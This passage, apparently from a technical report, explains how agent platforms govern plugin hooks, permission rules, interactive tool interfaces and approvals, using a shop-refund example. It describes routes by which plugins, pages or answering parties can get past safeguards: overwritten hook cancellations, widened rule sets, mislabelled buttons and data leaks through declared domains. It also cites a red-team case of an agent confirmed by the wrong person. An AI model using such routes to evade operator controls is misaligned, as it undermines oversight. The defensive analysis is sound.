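```

Suppose the shop's platform asks for approval by default before any call to a new plugin. At first, it asks before calling `find_order` even though the tool is labelled read-only. The shop then gives the plugin's server a credential that can only read orders. Now the label is true whatever the server's code does, and the shop can allow the calls without asking. If `order_label` arrives with a destructive label, the platform can warn about it without verifying the label.

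Reading the code is another way to verify a label, but it works only while the code stays the same. The owner of a remote server can change its code without telling anyone, so restricting the credential is more reliable there. In either case, the verification should lapse when the tool's definition changes.

The same rule applies to retries. An unverified idempotent label should never permit an automatic retry, because if the label is wrong, the customer could get the refund twice.

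If a plugin labels everything destructive, people will learn to click through the extra prompts without reading them, so the operator should be able to correct bad labels.

Even when all four labels are accurate, they describe only the tool itself, and the risk also depends on what the agent did earlier. Model Context Protocol suggests that a policy engine could combine the labels with the session's history, for example by blocking open-world tools once a session has read private data.

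Such uses were rare in March 2026. No MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest thing in production was a read-only mode from GitHub, which about 17% of its users had enabled. Five proposals for more labels were open. The Model Context Protocol's list of open questions still includes how labels should relate to trust and human approval.

### Raw hooks and typed decisions

A plugin can also influence an action through a hook. In many frameworks, the host passes each hook a shared object that describes the event, and the hook changes the object directly. Suppose the shop's fraud plugin and a formatting plugin both have hooks that run before a refund. The fraud plugin's hook cancels the refund by setting a field on the object. The formatting plugin's hook runs next and overwrites that field with its own value, so the refund goes ahead and no error appears.

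Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, offers a stricter alternative in which the hook returns a decision and the framework applies it:

```
raw hook:        event.cancel = "order on hold"        # a later hook can overwrite this
typed decision:  return Deny(reason="order on hold")   # the framework blocks the call
```

Strands Agents' *Interventions* describes five possible decisions. *Proceed* lets the call continue, *deny* blocks it, and *confirm* pauses it until a person confirms. *Guide* cancels the call and gives the model instructions for improving it, such as adding a subject line to an email. *Transform* changes the content, for instance by blacking out a social security number.

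The framework runs handlers in the order in which the developer registered them. A denial stops the sequence, so putting a quick permission check first can avoid a call to a language model. If several handlers return guidance, the model receives all of it. When decisions conflict, denial takes precedence, followed by confirmation, guidance, transformation and permission to proceed.

Typed decisions let the framework distinguish a refusal from advice to try again, whereas a raw hook signals only that something cancelled the call.

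Order still matters for transformations, because only handlers registered after a transformation check the changed content. If a permission handler approves an email to one customer and a later handler changes the address, the email goes to an address that was never approved. A platform should run transformations before the checks, or repeat the checks afterwards, as the pipeline does when it evaluates policy again just before execution.

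A handler that returns *confirm* can also supply the answer, so the agent never pauses. Strands Agents' documentation uses this to approve a search automatically. This is convenient for the application's own developer, but a plugin with the same ability could approve its own actions. The typed layer prevents accidents between cooperating plugins, but it does not confine a hostile one, because it runs on top of the raw hooks in the same process.

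Claude Code and Codex run matching hooks in parallel, and in Codex any denial of a permission request wins. This works well for decisions because the strictest answer is the same in any order. But no hook can stop another from starting, so a hook that sends customer data to an outside fraud service will do so even when another hook has already refused a refund.

### When a hook fails

A hook can crash, time out or return something the host doesn't recognise. Strands Agents lets each handler declare what should happen then. By default, the error ends the agent's run. A handler can instead be set to *deny*, which suits a permission check, or *proceed*, which suits a log that the shop can do without. *Proceed* doesn't suit an evidence record, because the pipeline blocks any action it can't record.

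According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, Codex was less consistent. If a hook that runs before a tool call returned a field or value Codex did not support, Codex reported an error and continued with the call. One unsupported value was "ask", which Claude Code accepts. If an operator copied a policy script that used "ask" from Claude Code to Codex, the call could therefore have run without the approval the script was meant to require. Codex did fail closed when a hook's response included a permission change.

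Claude Code also lets a call go ahead if a hook depends on a tool server that isn't connected. The filter that decides whether a hook applies to a shell command is best-effort, and Anthropic advises operators to use permission rules, not hooks, for hard limits. For the shop, a flat ban on exporting the customer list belongs in the permission rules. A hook is better for finer questions, such as whether a delivery note looks like an address instruction.

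### Narrowing without widening

If plugins can only narrow permissions, the order in which they run stops mattering. Let P be the set of actions the operator permits, and let H₁ and H₂ be the actions two plugins would permit. The result is

```
permitted = P ∩ H₁ ∩ H₂
```

Intersections give the same answer in any order, and adding another plugin can never make the set larger.

In OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, a hook can veto a tool that the model sees, but it can't add a tool that the host left out or grant anything beyond the host's existing policies, according to OpenClaw's *Building plugins*. Claude Code handles a code repository's settings similarly. Anthropic explains that the repository's deny and ask rules apply at once because they only restrict, while its allow rules take effect only after the user has reviewed them and trusted the folder.

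In Claude Code, a hook that returns "allow" can't override a deny rule or an ask rule, but it can skip the prompt that would otherwise appear for a call that no rule mentions. An operator who needs a person to see every refund should therefore write an ask rule for refunds rather than rely on the default prompt.

A larger exception applies to mods, Anthropic's name for plugins whose JavaScript functions run inside Claude Code's process. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed (administrator-controlled) settings and no Team or Enterprise login. Deploying managed settings prevents this by default.

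### Letting another party answer the prompts

Agent platforms let other parties answer permission prompts so that the operator doesn't have to stay beside the agent to approve its calls. These parties can be a security plugin, a team's approval service or an app on the operator's phone. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that a party trusted only to answer prompts could also change the rules that governed later answers. Their fix checks every such change at the one step that all answers pass through.

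They also worked out which changes a platform can safely accept. Let R be a policy and M(R) the set of actions it denies. The operator starts with policy R₀, and each accepted change leads to a new policy. The arrangement is safe if everything the operator denied at the start stays denied:

```
M(R) ⊇ M(R₀)   for every reachable policy R
```

Rules that require a prompt don't count towards M(R), since the answering party can simply answer the prompt.

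Many platforms store rules without recording who wrote them. These platforms can accept an update only if it keeps every currently denied action denied. This condition is sufficient because if no update removes an action from the denied set, the final set still contains the original one. Fei and colleagues prove that it is also necessary. Without a record of authorship, the platform can't rule out that the operator wrote every current rule, so it has to refuse any deletion that would permit something new.

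If the platform records who wrote each rule, it can allow more changes. It checks each author's rules separately and lets a party narrow only what its own rules deny.

### Two plugins and three rules

The shop starts with one rule, and each of its plugins adds another while it runs:

| Rule | Author |
|---|---|
| Never export the customer list | Shop |
| No refunds to a new card | Fraud plugin |
| No labels to foreign addresses | Returns plugin |

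M(R₀) contains only the export, while M(R) now contains all three actions. The returns plugin added its rule because its customs form was broken. An update fixes the form, and the plugin sends the platform a request to remove the rule.

Removing the returns plugin's rule is harmless because the export stays denied. But a platform that doesn't record who wrote each rule must refuse the removal, because the shop might have written the rule, and someone at the shop then has to delete it by hand. A platform that records authors removes the rule, because the record shows that it belongs to the returns plugin. If the returns plugin requests removal of the ban on refunds to new cards, the platform refuses, because that rule belongs to the fraud plugin.

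Recording only whether the shop or a plugin wrote a rule would protect the shop's rule, but the returns plugin could still remove the fraud plugin's rule.

Duplicate rules cause a subtler problem. Suppose the fraud plugin adds its own copy of the export ban. A platform that checks each step in isolation might let the plugin delete the shop's copy, since the export stays denied. Later it might let the plugin delete its own copy, since only the plugin's rule now denies the export. After both steps, the export is possible. An automatic clean-up followed by an uninstallation could cause this without anyone intending it.

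The simplest remedy is to let a party delete or replace only rules that carry its own label. This blocks a few harmless changes, but the platform never has to work out whether rules overlap, which can be hard. Fei and colleagues prove that deciding whether the remaining rules cover a deleted one is coNP-hard if the rules mix different kinds of wildcard, so no efficient method is known for every case.

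Labels also let a platform remove a plugin's rules without removing the operator's. Google's Gemini CLI labels each rule from an extension with the extension's name, and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Without labels, no procedure can always distinguish a plugin's rule from an identical one that the operator wrote.

However, authorship records can't protect every kind of check. Some sandboxes treat allow rules as a complete list of the places a program may reach. Any party that adds a place to that list widens the sandbox for everyone, no matter who wrote the other entries. The platform has to take such a list from a source that no plugin or answering party can change.

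### Answers that become rules

When someone answers "always allow", the platform may save a broader rule than the question suggested. For example, a supervisor might answer "always" when asked to approve a postage label for Vienna, and the platform might save permission for all foreign labels. If the newest matching rule takes precedence, that permission overrides the shop's ban on shipping to a particular country.

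Fei and colleagues prove that a platform can avoid this in two general ways. It can save permission for only the exact call it asked about, or it can ensure that a saved permission never takes precedence over a denial. They simulated 5,000 runs for each way of combining rules. No run lost a restriction when denials always took precedence, but 2,567 did when the newest rule took precedence and 2,591 did when rules had numerical priorities. Either remedy reduced both numbers to zero.

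According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only if the prompt can show everything that choice would allow.

### Testing the bounds

Fei and colleagues used three facts about a permission design to predict whether it would keep the operator's restrictions: what another party may change, how the platform combines matching rules, and whether it records who wrote each rule. Their predictions were correct for all thirteen designs they examined, across ten agent systems. Five designs kept the restrictions and seven did not. In the remaining design, the permission check kept them but the sandbox did not.

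The evidence is stronger for some of the thirteen designs than for others. The team ran nine of them, each in two releases, and had written down five of the predictions before the first run. It checked the other four designs only against source code or a policy model, so for those the prediction and the "observation" both come from reading how the system works. The same team also chose the designs and decided which facts applied. A test by another team would be useful, but thirteen correct predictions out of thirteen, with outcomes in both directions, are still good support.

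To test the repair, the team compared seven filters in 20,000 simulated random runs in which three parties sent changes to a shared set of rules. The four filters that respected the bounds kept all of the operator's restrictions in every run. A filter that protected only the deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, which shows that protecting one check can leave another that reads the same rules unprotected. All seven filters took at most 1.2 milliseconds to decide. The team also built the repair into local copies of Claude Code, and the restrictions held in all 42 runs.

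The simulation also exposed an easy mistake, which is to judge permanent rules together with temporary ones that last only for the current session. If a filter lets the agent delete a permanent rule because a temporary one covers the same action, the action becomes possible when the session ends. When the filters judged all the settings together in this way, a filter that read the rules lost restrictions in 238 of the 20,000 runs, and one that recorded authors lost them in 51. The filter has to run a separate check on the rules that each kind of session will load.

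### What plugins in a marketplace actually need

A repair is little use if it breaks the plugins that people rely on. Fei and colleagues looked at Anthropic's community marketplace for Claude Code, which listed 2,277 plugins, and managed to fetch 2,227 of them:

| Plugins with | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any hook | 714 | 32.1% |
| A hook that can answer a prompt | 253 | 11.4% |
| A hook for permission requests specifically | 23 | 1.0% |
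| Policy updates in their answers | 2 | 0.1% |

Banning plugins from answering prompts would affect 253 plugins, including security tools. Restricting changes to the rules would affect the update path of two plugins. Both plugins should keep working, because they send temporary changes to the working folders or the permission mode, which the repair still accepts.

The survey covers one public marketplace, and companies may use rule changes more in their private plugins. Rule changes are more common in tools that forward prompts to a phone, web page or chat. Of 70 such tools the team examined, 25 let the person choose among suggested rule changes, most likely because people on a phone want an "always allow" button. The repair still saves most allow rules, but those that the sandbox reads last for one session at most, so some users would have to answer the same question again the next day.

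### Settings that only an administrator can change

Until the platform records authors, Fei and colleagues recommend that Claude Code operators keep important denials in managed settings, which no answer to a prompt can change. They also recommend taking the sandbox's list of permitted hosts from managed settings.

Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore permission rules from any source but their own. They can set both Claude Code and Codex to ignore all hooks except managed ones. Installing a policy hook in GitHub's Copilot requires elevated privileges, and on Linux and macOS the system's root account must own the file. GitHub says these hooks run outside the session's sandbox, so the sandbox can't disable them.

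The protection has to cover everything the hook uses. OpenAI notes that Codex applies the managed configuration but doesn't distribute the scripts that managed hooks run, so the company has to install them itself. If an ordinary user account can edit a script, a plugin running under that account may be able to edit it too, and Codex will run the edited script even though the configuration is locked.

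Locking everything down has drawbacks. If the shop blocks all hooks except its own, the fraud plugin's hook stops working. In Claude Code, the administrator can force-enable the fraud plugin to keep its hook, but then has to review the plugin and every update. Employees who wait weeks for a useful plugin may install it on a machine the company doesn't manage, where none of these settings apply.

Openness also has drawbacks, mostly for users. In the ecosystem that Kapner describes, maintainers and users have to establish trust on their own. In practice, most employees won't read a plugin before they install it. If 200 employees did each spend half an hour reading the same plugin, the company would spend 100 hours on one review, and most of the reviewers wouldn't be security specialists.

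A reasonable compromise is to let anyone add restrictions but require an administrator to approve anything that adds powers. The fraud plugin could then ban refunds to new cards on the day an employee installs it, but it would need approval before proposing a refund. Even in a shop with one employee, the owner can apply part of this by keeping the denials in a file that only the computer's administrator account can write, and running the agent and its plugins under an everyday account.

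## How generated interfaces are rendered and how their buttons act

Anna, the support employee in the refund example, sees an order page with a "Refund in full" button, but never a proposal or an action descriptor. The page may come from the shop or a tool server, or a model may have just composed it. Whoever wrote the page chose both the button's label and the message that a click sends, and nothing forces the two to match.

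Platforms produce such pages in three main ways:

| Design | What the author supplies | What draws it | Where a click goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Apps | A web page with its own code | A sandboxed frame in the host | To the host |
| A2UI | A list of components and their data | The host's own interface code | To the agent, as a named event |
| Generated application | A whole program | The user's browser | Wherever the program sends it, often a database |

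With MCP Apps and A2UI, a click produces a message that the host can inspect and refuse. In a generated application, clicks take effect without such a check unless someone builds one.

### MCP Apps: a web page in a locked frame

MCP Apps became the first official extension to the Model Context Protocol in January 2026. The first hosts to support it were Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and a preview edition of Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The extension lets a tool server show a dashboard, a form or a checkout page inside the conversation, so third-party JavaScript runs inside the host.

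*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the extension's specification, requires the server to declare each page in advance as a template with an address that starts with `ui://`. A tool's metadata points to the template, so the host can fetch it, inspect it and store its hash before anyone uses the tool. The template for an order page, for example, contains the layout and buttons, and the tool's result later supplies the data for order 7315. An earlier design sent the whole page inside the tool's result, which was easier for server developers but harder to review.

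Reviewing a template has limits, because the template can be an almost empty shell that renders whatever it receives. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Claude's feature for model-written interfaces already runs on MCP Apps. Nobody can review in advance what a model will write during a conversation, so the operator has to rely on the frame for these interfaces.

The frame keeps the page away from the host's own screen contents, cookies and storage. If the host is itself a website, it must put a second frame with a different web origin between itself and the page. This isolation doesn't protect the user from what the page displays. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a warning from the internet company Akamai that MCP Apps could bring deceptive content and phishing into AI applications. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge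 this risk and advise hosts to mark clearly where the frame begins and ends. However, their specification lets a server request a page with no visible border, and a careful host should ignore that request.

### Outside connections

A content security policy lists the places a web page may contact, and the browser enforces it. In MCP Apps, the server declares the domains its page needs, and the host builds the policy from that declaration. The host must block every undeclared domain, so if the server declares none, the page can't contact any outside server. The host may also refuse declared domains.

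A page can bypass the pipeline by sending data to a domain it has declared. For example, if the order page declares an analytics company's address, its script can send a customer's name and purchases there without calling a tool, so the pipeline makes no decision and writes no record. A domain declared only for images is safer but can still leak data, because every image request sends some information to the other server.

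An operator who wants every disclosure to pass through the checkpoint should therefore refuse outside domains by default. Most simple pages can still work, since a template can include its own scripts and images, and the page can get fresh data by calling a tool. Live maps and embedded videos won't work until someone reviews their domains.

### A click on "Refund in full"

In an MCP App, Anna's refund works like this:

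1. The model calls `show_order` for order 7315, and the host draws the template in a frame.
2. The page reports that it is ready. The host sends it the arguments of the call and then the result, and the page draws the order and its button.
3. Anna clicks. The page's script sends the host a `tools/call` message that names `refund_order` and the order number. The message has the same format as any other tool call in the protocol.
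4. The host checks that interfaces are allowed to call this tool, and passes the request to the pipeline. The pipeline builds the action descriptor and asks the supervisor.
5. The pipeline pays the refund, and the host returns the result to the page.

The pipeline in step 4 is the operator's addition. Under the specification alone, a host could forward the click straight to the server.

Salomon demonstrated the same sequence with a music page. According to AI Engineer (2026), clicking a song's favourite button sends the host a request to call a tool on Spotify's server, and the host decides whether to make the call. The click alone doesn't show that Spotify saved the song.

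The message in step 3 doesn't show that a person clicked, because the page's script can send it at any time, for instance as soon as the page loads. The working group for MCP Apps is also exploring a proposal called App Tools, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as letting an agent operate an open page more like a human would. The pipeline should record only that the request came through the order page in Anna's session, because it has no evidence for anything more specific.

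A page can also influence the agent without calling a tool. It can send one kind of message that adds text to the conversation under the user's name, and another that adds text for the model to read on later turns. These messages are not effects themselves, but they can lead to effects. For example, if the order page adds a note that the customer has agreed to a partial refund, the model may later propose that refund. The record should then list the page among the sources the model had read.

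A page can also request that the host open a web address in the user's browser. The address can contain data, so the pipeline should treat the request as a possible disclosure and check it like any other action.

### What the specification requires and what it leaves to the host

Besides "must" and "should", the specification uses "may" for options. In the stable version of 26 January 2026, the duties that matter most here are as follows:

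| What the host does | Status |
|---|---|
| Put the page in a sandboxed frame | Must |
| Block connections to undeclared domains | Must |
| Keep interface-only tools out of the model's list | Must |
| Reject a page's call to a tool not open to interfaces | Must |
| Warn the user when a page needs outside domains | Should |
| Log each page's content security policy | Should |
| Ask the user before forwarding a page's tool call | May |
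| Ask the user before posting a page's message in the chat | May |
| Show the user what a page adds to the model's context | May |

The specification also tells hosts to log the calls that pages start, but that instruction contains none of the three words. The specification therefore requires isolation but leaves consent optional.

This makes the protocol's announcement of its July 2026 version misleading. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), every action started by an interface takes the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The messages do have the same format and reach the same host, but the core protocol only recommends asking the user about sensitive tool calls, and the extension only permits asking about calls from a page. A host can comply with both without ever asking the user. According to the January launch post, hosts *can* require approval, which is more accurate.

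Compliance tests may not change this. Model Context Protocol's charter for the working group includes plans for a test suite that covers sandboxing, permissions, content security policy and auditability, but it doesn't mention consent. However, the specification lets a host refuse any message from a page or hold it for approval, so an operator can send every button press through the full pipeline and still comply.

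### Tools that only the interface can call

A server can hide a tool from the model and offer it only to its pages. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* suggests this for refresh buttons, page controls and form submissions, which would otherwise clutter the model's context. The tool's `visibility` field lists who may call it:

```
["model", "app"]   the model and the server's own pages (the default)
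["app"]            only the server's own pages
["model"]          only the model
```

Interface-only tools are easy to overlook when writing a policy. Suppose the shop checks refunds with a hook on the model's tool calls, and the server has an interface-only tool called `submit_refund_form`. The model never calls that tool, so the hook never runs and refunds made through the form go unchecked. An operator who asks the model to list its tools won't find it either. An inventory of the functions that cause effects has to be built from the server's complete tool list.

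By default, if the developer of `refund_order` leaves the field out, the server's pages can call the tool as freely as the model can. Setting the field to `["model"]` stops pages from calling a tool that none of them needs.

None of these values grants permission. In July 2026, OpenAI deprecated its own older field for this purpose, which has the value "private", but it still supports the field for existing integrations. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* explains that "private" hides a tool from the model but does not determine whether pages can call it. A reviewer could easily take "private" to mean that the tool is protected.

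### Arguments withheld until approval

A page can appear on screen before the user has approved the tool call behind it. Until May 2026, ChatGPT loaded the call's arguments into the page (OpenAI calls it a widget) at the start. For tools that need approval, it now delivers them only after the user approves. OpenAI's *Reference* tells developers to expect an empty value until then.

OpenAI lists this among fixes and improvements and gives no reason for it, but withholding the arguments until the user decides prevents the widget from disclosing them early. Suppose the model proposes to order a postage label, and the courier's widget appears while Anna is still deciding. If the widget already has the customer's address and may contact the courier's domain, it can send the address before Anna approves or refuses the order.

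Other hosts don't have to do the same. Under the MCP Apps specification, a host sends the tool's arguments to the page once the page is ready, and may stream partial arguments while the model is still writing them. A host that does this for a tool with an approval step has the problem that OpenAI removed. The fix is simple, since the page only has to show a waiting message until someone answers the approval request.

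It is less clear how often ChatGPT asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says write operations in custom apps are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation". In the same month, OpenAI let users choose whether connected apps ask every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. Custom apps may be an exception to that setting. OpenAI describes a widget's tool calls only as mirroring the model's, so an administrator would need to click a button in a test widget to see whether ChatGPT asks.

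The whitepaper also states that a widget has no permissions beyond those its tools declare. This limits the risk, but a tool that pays refunds already declares enough permissions for its widget to do harm. OpenAI also warns administrators there about misleading widgets that encourage unsafe actions.

### A2UI: components from an approved catalogue

A2UI is an open format in which an agent describes an interface instead of programming it. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) presents it as an alternative to sending web pages across organisations. The host keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as a card, a button and a text field. The agent sends a list of components to display, and the host draws them with its own code, without running any code from the agent.

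Catalogues differ between hosts. Google Cloud documents two for its Gemini Enterprise product, a basic one and a richer one in Google's design style. A host can also add its own components.

Clicks are handled differently than in MCP Apps. The agent first sends a message that names a catalogue and lists the components. The host checks the message against a schema and draws the screen. When Anna clicks a button, the host sends the agent an event containing a name and any data the button was set up to include. The agent interprets the event and proposes a tool call, which goes to the pipeline.

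If the agent belongs to another company, sending it the event may disclose private data, because the event can include whatever Anna typed into the form. That company could also act on the event with its own systems, where the shop has no checkpoint. The host therefore has to send events for outside agents through the pipeline before they leave.

The catalogue reliably keeps out unknown components and the agent's code. It can't judge whether a permitted button is honest. In the examples in A2UI's documentation, the text on a button and the event it sends are separate fields. The following message uses the same layout:

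```
{ "id": "caption", "component": "Text", "text": "Print label" }
{ "id": "button1", "component": "Button", "child": "caption",
  "action": { "event": { "name": "refund_in_full" } } }
```

Both components are in the catalogue and every field has the right type, so the host draws a "Print label" button that requests a refund. Even without an attacker, a model could produce this by mixing up two orders' buttons.

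A2UI's native look makes such a button more convincing. Google considers it an advantage that the agent's output matches the rest of the application, and the match does help accessibility and ease of use. But it also removes the visible boundary that MCP Apps recommends as a protection against misleading content. A host can restore some of that boundary by drawing agent-made screens in a labelled panel.

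The shop can fix the mismatch properly for the actions it cares about by writing a component for each one. For refunds, it adds a `RefundButton` component to its catalogue that accepts only an order number. The shop's code sets the caption and the event, so the agent can choose whether the button appears but can't change either. The pipeline accepts refund events only from that component. This approach is manageable for a shop with ten risky actions but less so for a general assistant.

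### AegisUI: trying to detect malicious interfaces

Another approach is to scan each interface before the host draws it. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) tested this on 4,000 artificial payloads, each describing one screen in a structured format. Of these, 3,000 were harmless screens for purposes such as booking and online shopping, and 1,000 were malicious screens made by altering harmless ones. All of them passed the schema check.

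The malicious screens belong to five families. Most have a remedy that doesn't depend on recognising an attack:

| Family | What the altered screen does | Remedy without a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing interface | Adds fields for passwords or card numbers | Partial: the host collects secrets only in its own window |
| Data leakage | Fills a display field from internal data, such as a social security number | The server checks permission for every field |
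| Layout abuse | Adds 6 to 12 nested layers and 15 to 40 filler components | The host limits depth and size |
| Manipulative interface | Puts a harmless caption on a destructive action | The platform writes the caption |
| Workflow anomaly | Lets an approval run before the required input is complete | The server enforces the order of steps |

Uddin and Hajira described each screen with 18 numbers, such as how many components it has, how deeply they are nested, and how many captions contain words like "password". They then compared three detectors on 800 screens that they had kept out of training, 200 of them malicious. The last column below applies the results to a platform on which 1 screen in 1,000 is malicious:

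| Detector | Training | Malicious screens caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 | Share of alarms that are true at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | No labels | 87 | 28 | 0.9% |
| Autoencoder | Harmless screens only | 147 | 39 | 1.1% |
| Random Forest | Labelled examples of both | 148 | 3 | 12.9% |

The Random Forest has a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%, so it may seem odd that most of its alarms would be wrong. The reason is that malicious screens are rare outside the test, where a quarter of the screens were malicious. Take 100,000 screens, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 74% of those, or 74. It also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 500:

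```
true share of alarms = 74 / (74 + 499.5) ≈ 13%
```

About seven alarms in eight would be false, and 26 malicious screens would get through. The rate of 1 malicious screen in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published how common they are. The share of alarms that would be correct, 13%, is also uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on only three false alarms. Across the 95% confidence interval for that rate, the share ranges from about 5% to 42%.

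The Random Forest's misses matter more than its average suggests. It caught every case of layout abuse, but a simple size limit would stop those anyway. It did worst on manipulative interfaces, where one or two buttons have the wrong caption and the rest of the screen is normal. Uddin and Hajira explain that their features describe the screen as a whole, so one bad button among 20 components hardly changes them. They suggest examining components individually. They also say they have not tested the model against attackers who know the features and try to avoid them, or on traffic from a real agent.

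A security team can still use a detector like this to choose which screens to look at first, since reviewing 574 alarms is much less work than reviewing 100,000 screens. An operator with no history of attacks could start with the autoencoder, which needs only harmless examples, although its 6.5% false-alarm rate would make it impractical to block a screen on every alarm. Neither detector should decide whether a refund goes ahead, because the shop loses money if the detector misses a screen that can pay out by itself. The pipeline still applies the refund rules to a missed screen if its buttons can only make proposals.

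### Generated applications that talk to a database

A model can also write a complete application. An employee at the shop might describe an admin screen for customer records and have a working one an hour later. Such applications often keep their data in a hosted database that the browser can query directly, so the developer doesn't have to write a server.

Suppose the screen has a "Delete customer" button. When Anna clicks it, the generated code in her browser sends a delete request to the database's web address with a key that identifies the application. The database checks the key, applies its own rules, and deletes the record. The agent platform may have written the application last month, but it isn't involved in the click, so it doesn't check the deletion against policy, send a supervisor an approval request, or record the deletion in the shop's evidence record.

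In this design, the database's rules are the only real protection. Row-level security decides, for each row, whether the current user may read or change it. A typical rule lets customers see only their own orders. In PostgreSQL, if a table has row-level security turned on but no rules, an ordinary user gets no rows from it. This default is safe, but it applies only once someone has turned the feature on.

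CVE-2025-48757 concerns web applications built with Lovable, a service that generates them from written descriptions. Row-level security was missing or too weak, so people could read or change data without logging in. The remedy is a correct row-level security rule for every table.

This kind of omission is easy to miss because the application works. The author logs in, sees the right orders and publishes the site. A missing rule produces no error message, and the application may hide other people's orders by filtering them in the browser. Only a request sent directly to the database shows that the filter was the only barrier. The shop should test with direct requests, once without logging in, once as an ordinary customer and once as an employee who isn't allowed to delete anything. It should also check that each can still read what they are supposed to.

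Row-level security can't do everything the pipeline does. It can establish that Anna may change order 7315, but it doesn't normally wait for a supervisor's approval, and it has no record of what an agent read before proposing the change. Developers also often give administration screens a key that skips the row rules, because an administrator needs to see every row. If that key reaches the browser, anyone who can open the page can copy it.

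The shop can keep generated screens for reading data but prevent them from changing customer records directly. It gives the application a database account that can only read the permitted rows and add rows to a `proposals` table. The "Delete customer" button then adds a row requesting the deletion, which the pipeline handles like any other proposal. Even if the checkpoint is removed from the graph, the application can add requests but can't delete a customer.

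Having buttons propose changes takes more work than letting the browser write directly, and an employee's prototype with invented customers doesn't need it. For real data, the platform can reduce the work by giving the code generator a ready-made `propose` function and an account that can only call it. Generated code that attempts a direct deletion then fails the first time its author tests it.

### A button submits a proposal

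When a message reporting a click arrives, the pipeline can rely only on the connection the message used, the session that user logged in to, and the shop's own data. It can't rely on the button's caption, which the page's author wrote, or on the action's name and arguments, which the same author or a model chose. In an MCP App, a script may have sent the message without a click, and in any design the page may have been open since yesterday.

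A button should therefore do no more than submit a proposal, and the server should work out what the proposal means and whether the requester may carry it out. In the refund example:

```
the button sends:     action = "refund_in_full", order = 7315

the server resolves:  operation   refund               from the shop's list of actions
                      amount      €480.00              from the order and earlier refunds
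                      recipient   the original card    from the payment record
                      requester   Anna, via the page   from the session and the channel
                      authority   supervisor needed    from the policy
```

The button sends only the two values that the server can't derive from its own data. If it also sent an amount, a card number or an `approved: true` field, the server would have to ignore them or compare them with its own data. The server rejects any action name that isn't on the shop's list.

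Forms need the same treatment. Since July 2026, an MCP server that needs an answer in the middle of a call can send the host a question along with saved state, and the host returns the state with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol's example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the encoded state lists them. According to SC Media, Akamai warned that an attacker could alter such state while the client holds it. The server should sign the state or keep the list itself. Otherwise, the user might approve deleting three files while the server deletes three others.

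Old pages and double clicks cause more everyday trouble. If a colleague has already refunded order 7315, Anna's page may still show the button, but the server finds nothing left to refund and refuses. An action with no natural limit, such as a 20-euro goodwill credit, lacks this protection, so two clicks could mean two credits. To prevent this, the page can give each button it draws its own number, and the server can accept each number only once. A malicious page could invent more numbers, so the shop also needs a limit on credits per customer. The record can include the identifier that ChatGPT supplies for each displayed widget, which lets an investigator connect a call with the page it came from.

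The pipeline can check every click without asking for approval each time. Sorting a table doesn't need to leave the page. A refresh button calls a tool that only reads data, so the policy can allow it immediately. As AI Engineer notes, calls from a page don't have to wait for the model, so the delay is usually short.

Asking Anna to confirm a small action, such as a five-euro refund, wastes her time if she clicked a button that the shop drew itself. The shop knows what the `RefundButton` said, so it can accept her click as her decision. If a stranger wrote the page, the shop doesn't know what she read. The page might have shown "Refund €48.00" above a button that requests the full €480. The server would correctly calculate €480, find that Anna is allowed to refund that amount, and issue a refund she never agreed to. Requiring the page to report the amount it displayed would catch an honest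 mistake, but a page designed to deceive her would report €480. Someone therefore has to see the real amount on a screen that the page's author can't alter.

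## Approvals tied to the exact action

The supervisor needs a truthful screen, and her decision must apply only to Anna's refund. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives a two-part test for any approval. Someone who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

Many approvals don't establish both what was approved and that an authorized person approved it. If the agent asks in its own chat whether it may refund the customer, the agent writes the question, and anyone who can post in that chat can answer it. A one-time code sent to the supervisor's phone is harder to fake, but it isn't tied to a particular refund, so an agent that obtains the code can use it for a different one. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive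 reset and received two confirmations, both from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

An effect-bound approval passes the second half of the test. It is valid for exactly one action descriptor, works once and expires. With trusted rendering, platform code computes the request text from that descriptor, so the approver doesn't have to rely on what the agent or a plugin wrote.

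### What payment law already requires

EU payment rules already tie a customer's approval to the exact payment. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that asks a customer to authenticate an online payment must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. The bank may accept each code only once.

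The regulation also requires the elements behind the code, such as a password and a phone, to be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't compromise the other. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a password and a code typed into the same fake website amount to one factor, because the thief gets both. An approval key stored on the agent's machine has the same weakness.

In April 2026, member states' ambassadors approved a reform of EU payment law that also covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

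Digital signatures have a related principle, "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase in 1998. Strong cryptography alone can't ensure that people sign what they see. *Robust WYSIWYS*, by Josang and Alfayyadh, explains that a signature's security also depends on the integrity of the platform that runs the signing software.

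Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the principle "what you see is what you sign" is wrong if taken literally, because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits. The objection is correct, so displaying the data needs as much care as signing it. For example, in the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard for purchases by agents, the signature covers the merchant's identifier. But the sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, so two different payees can look the same.

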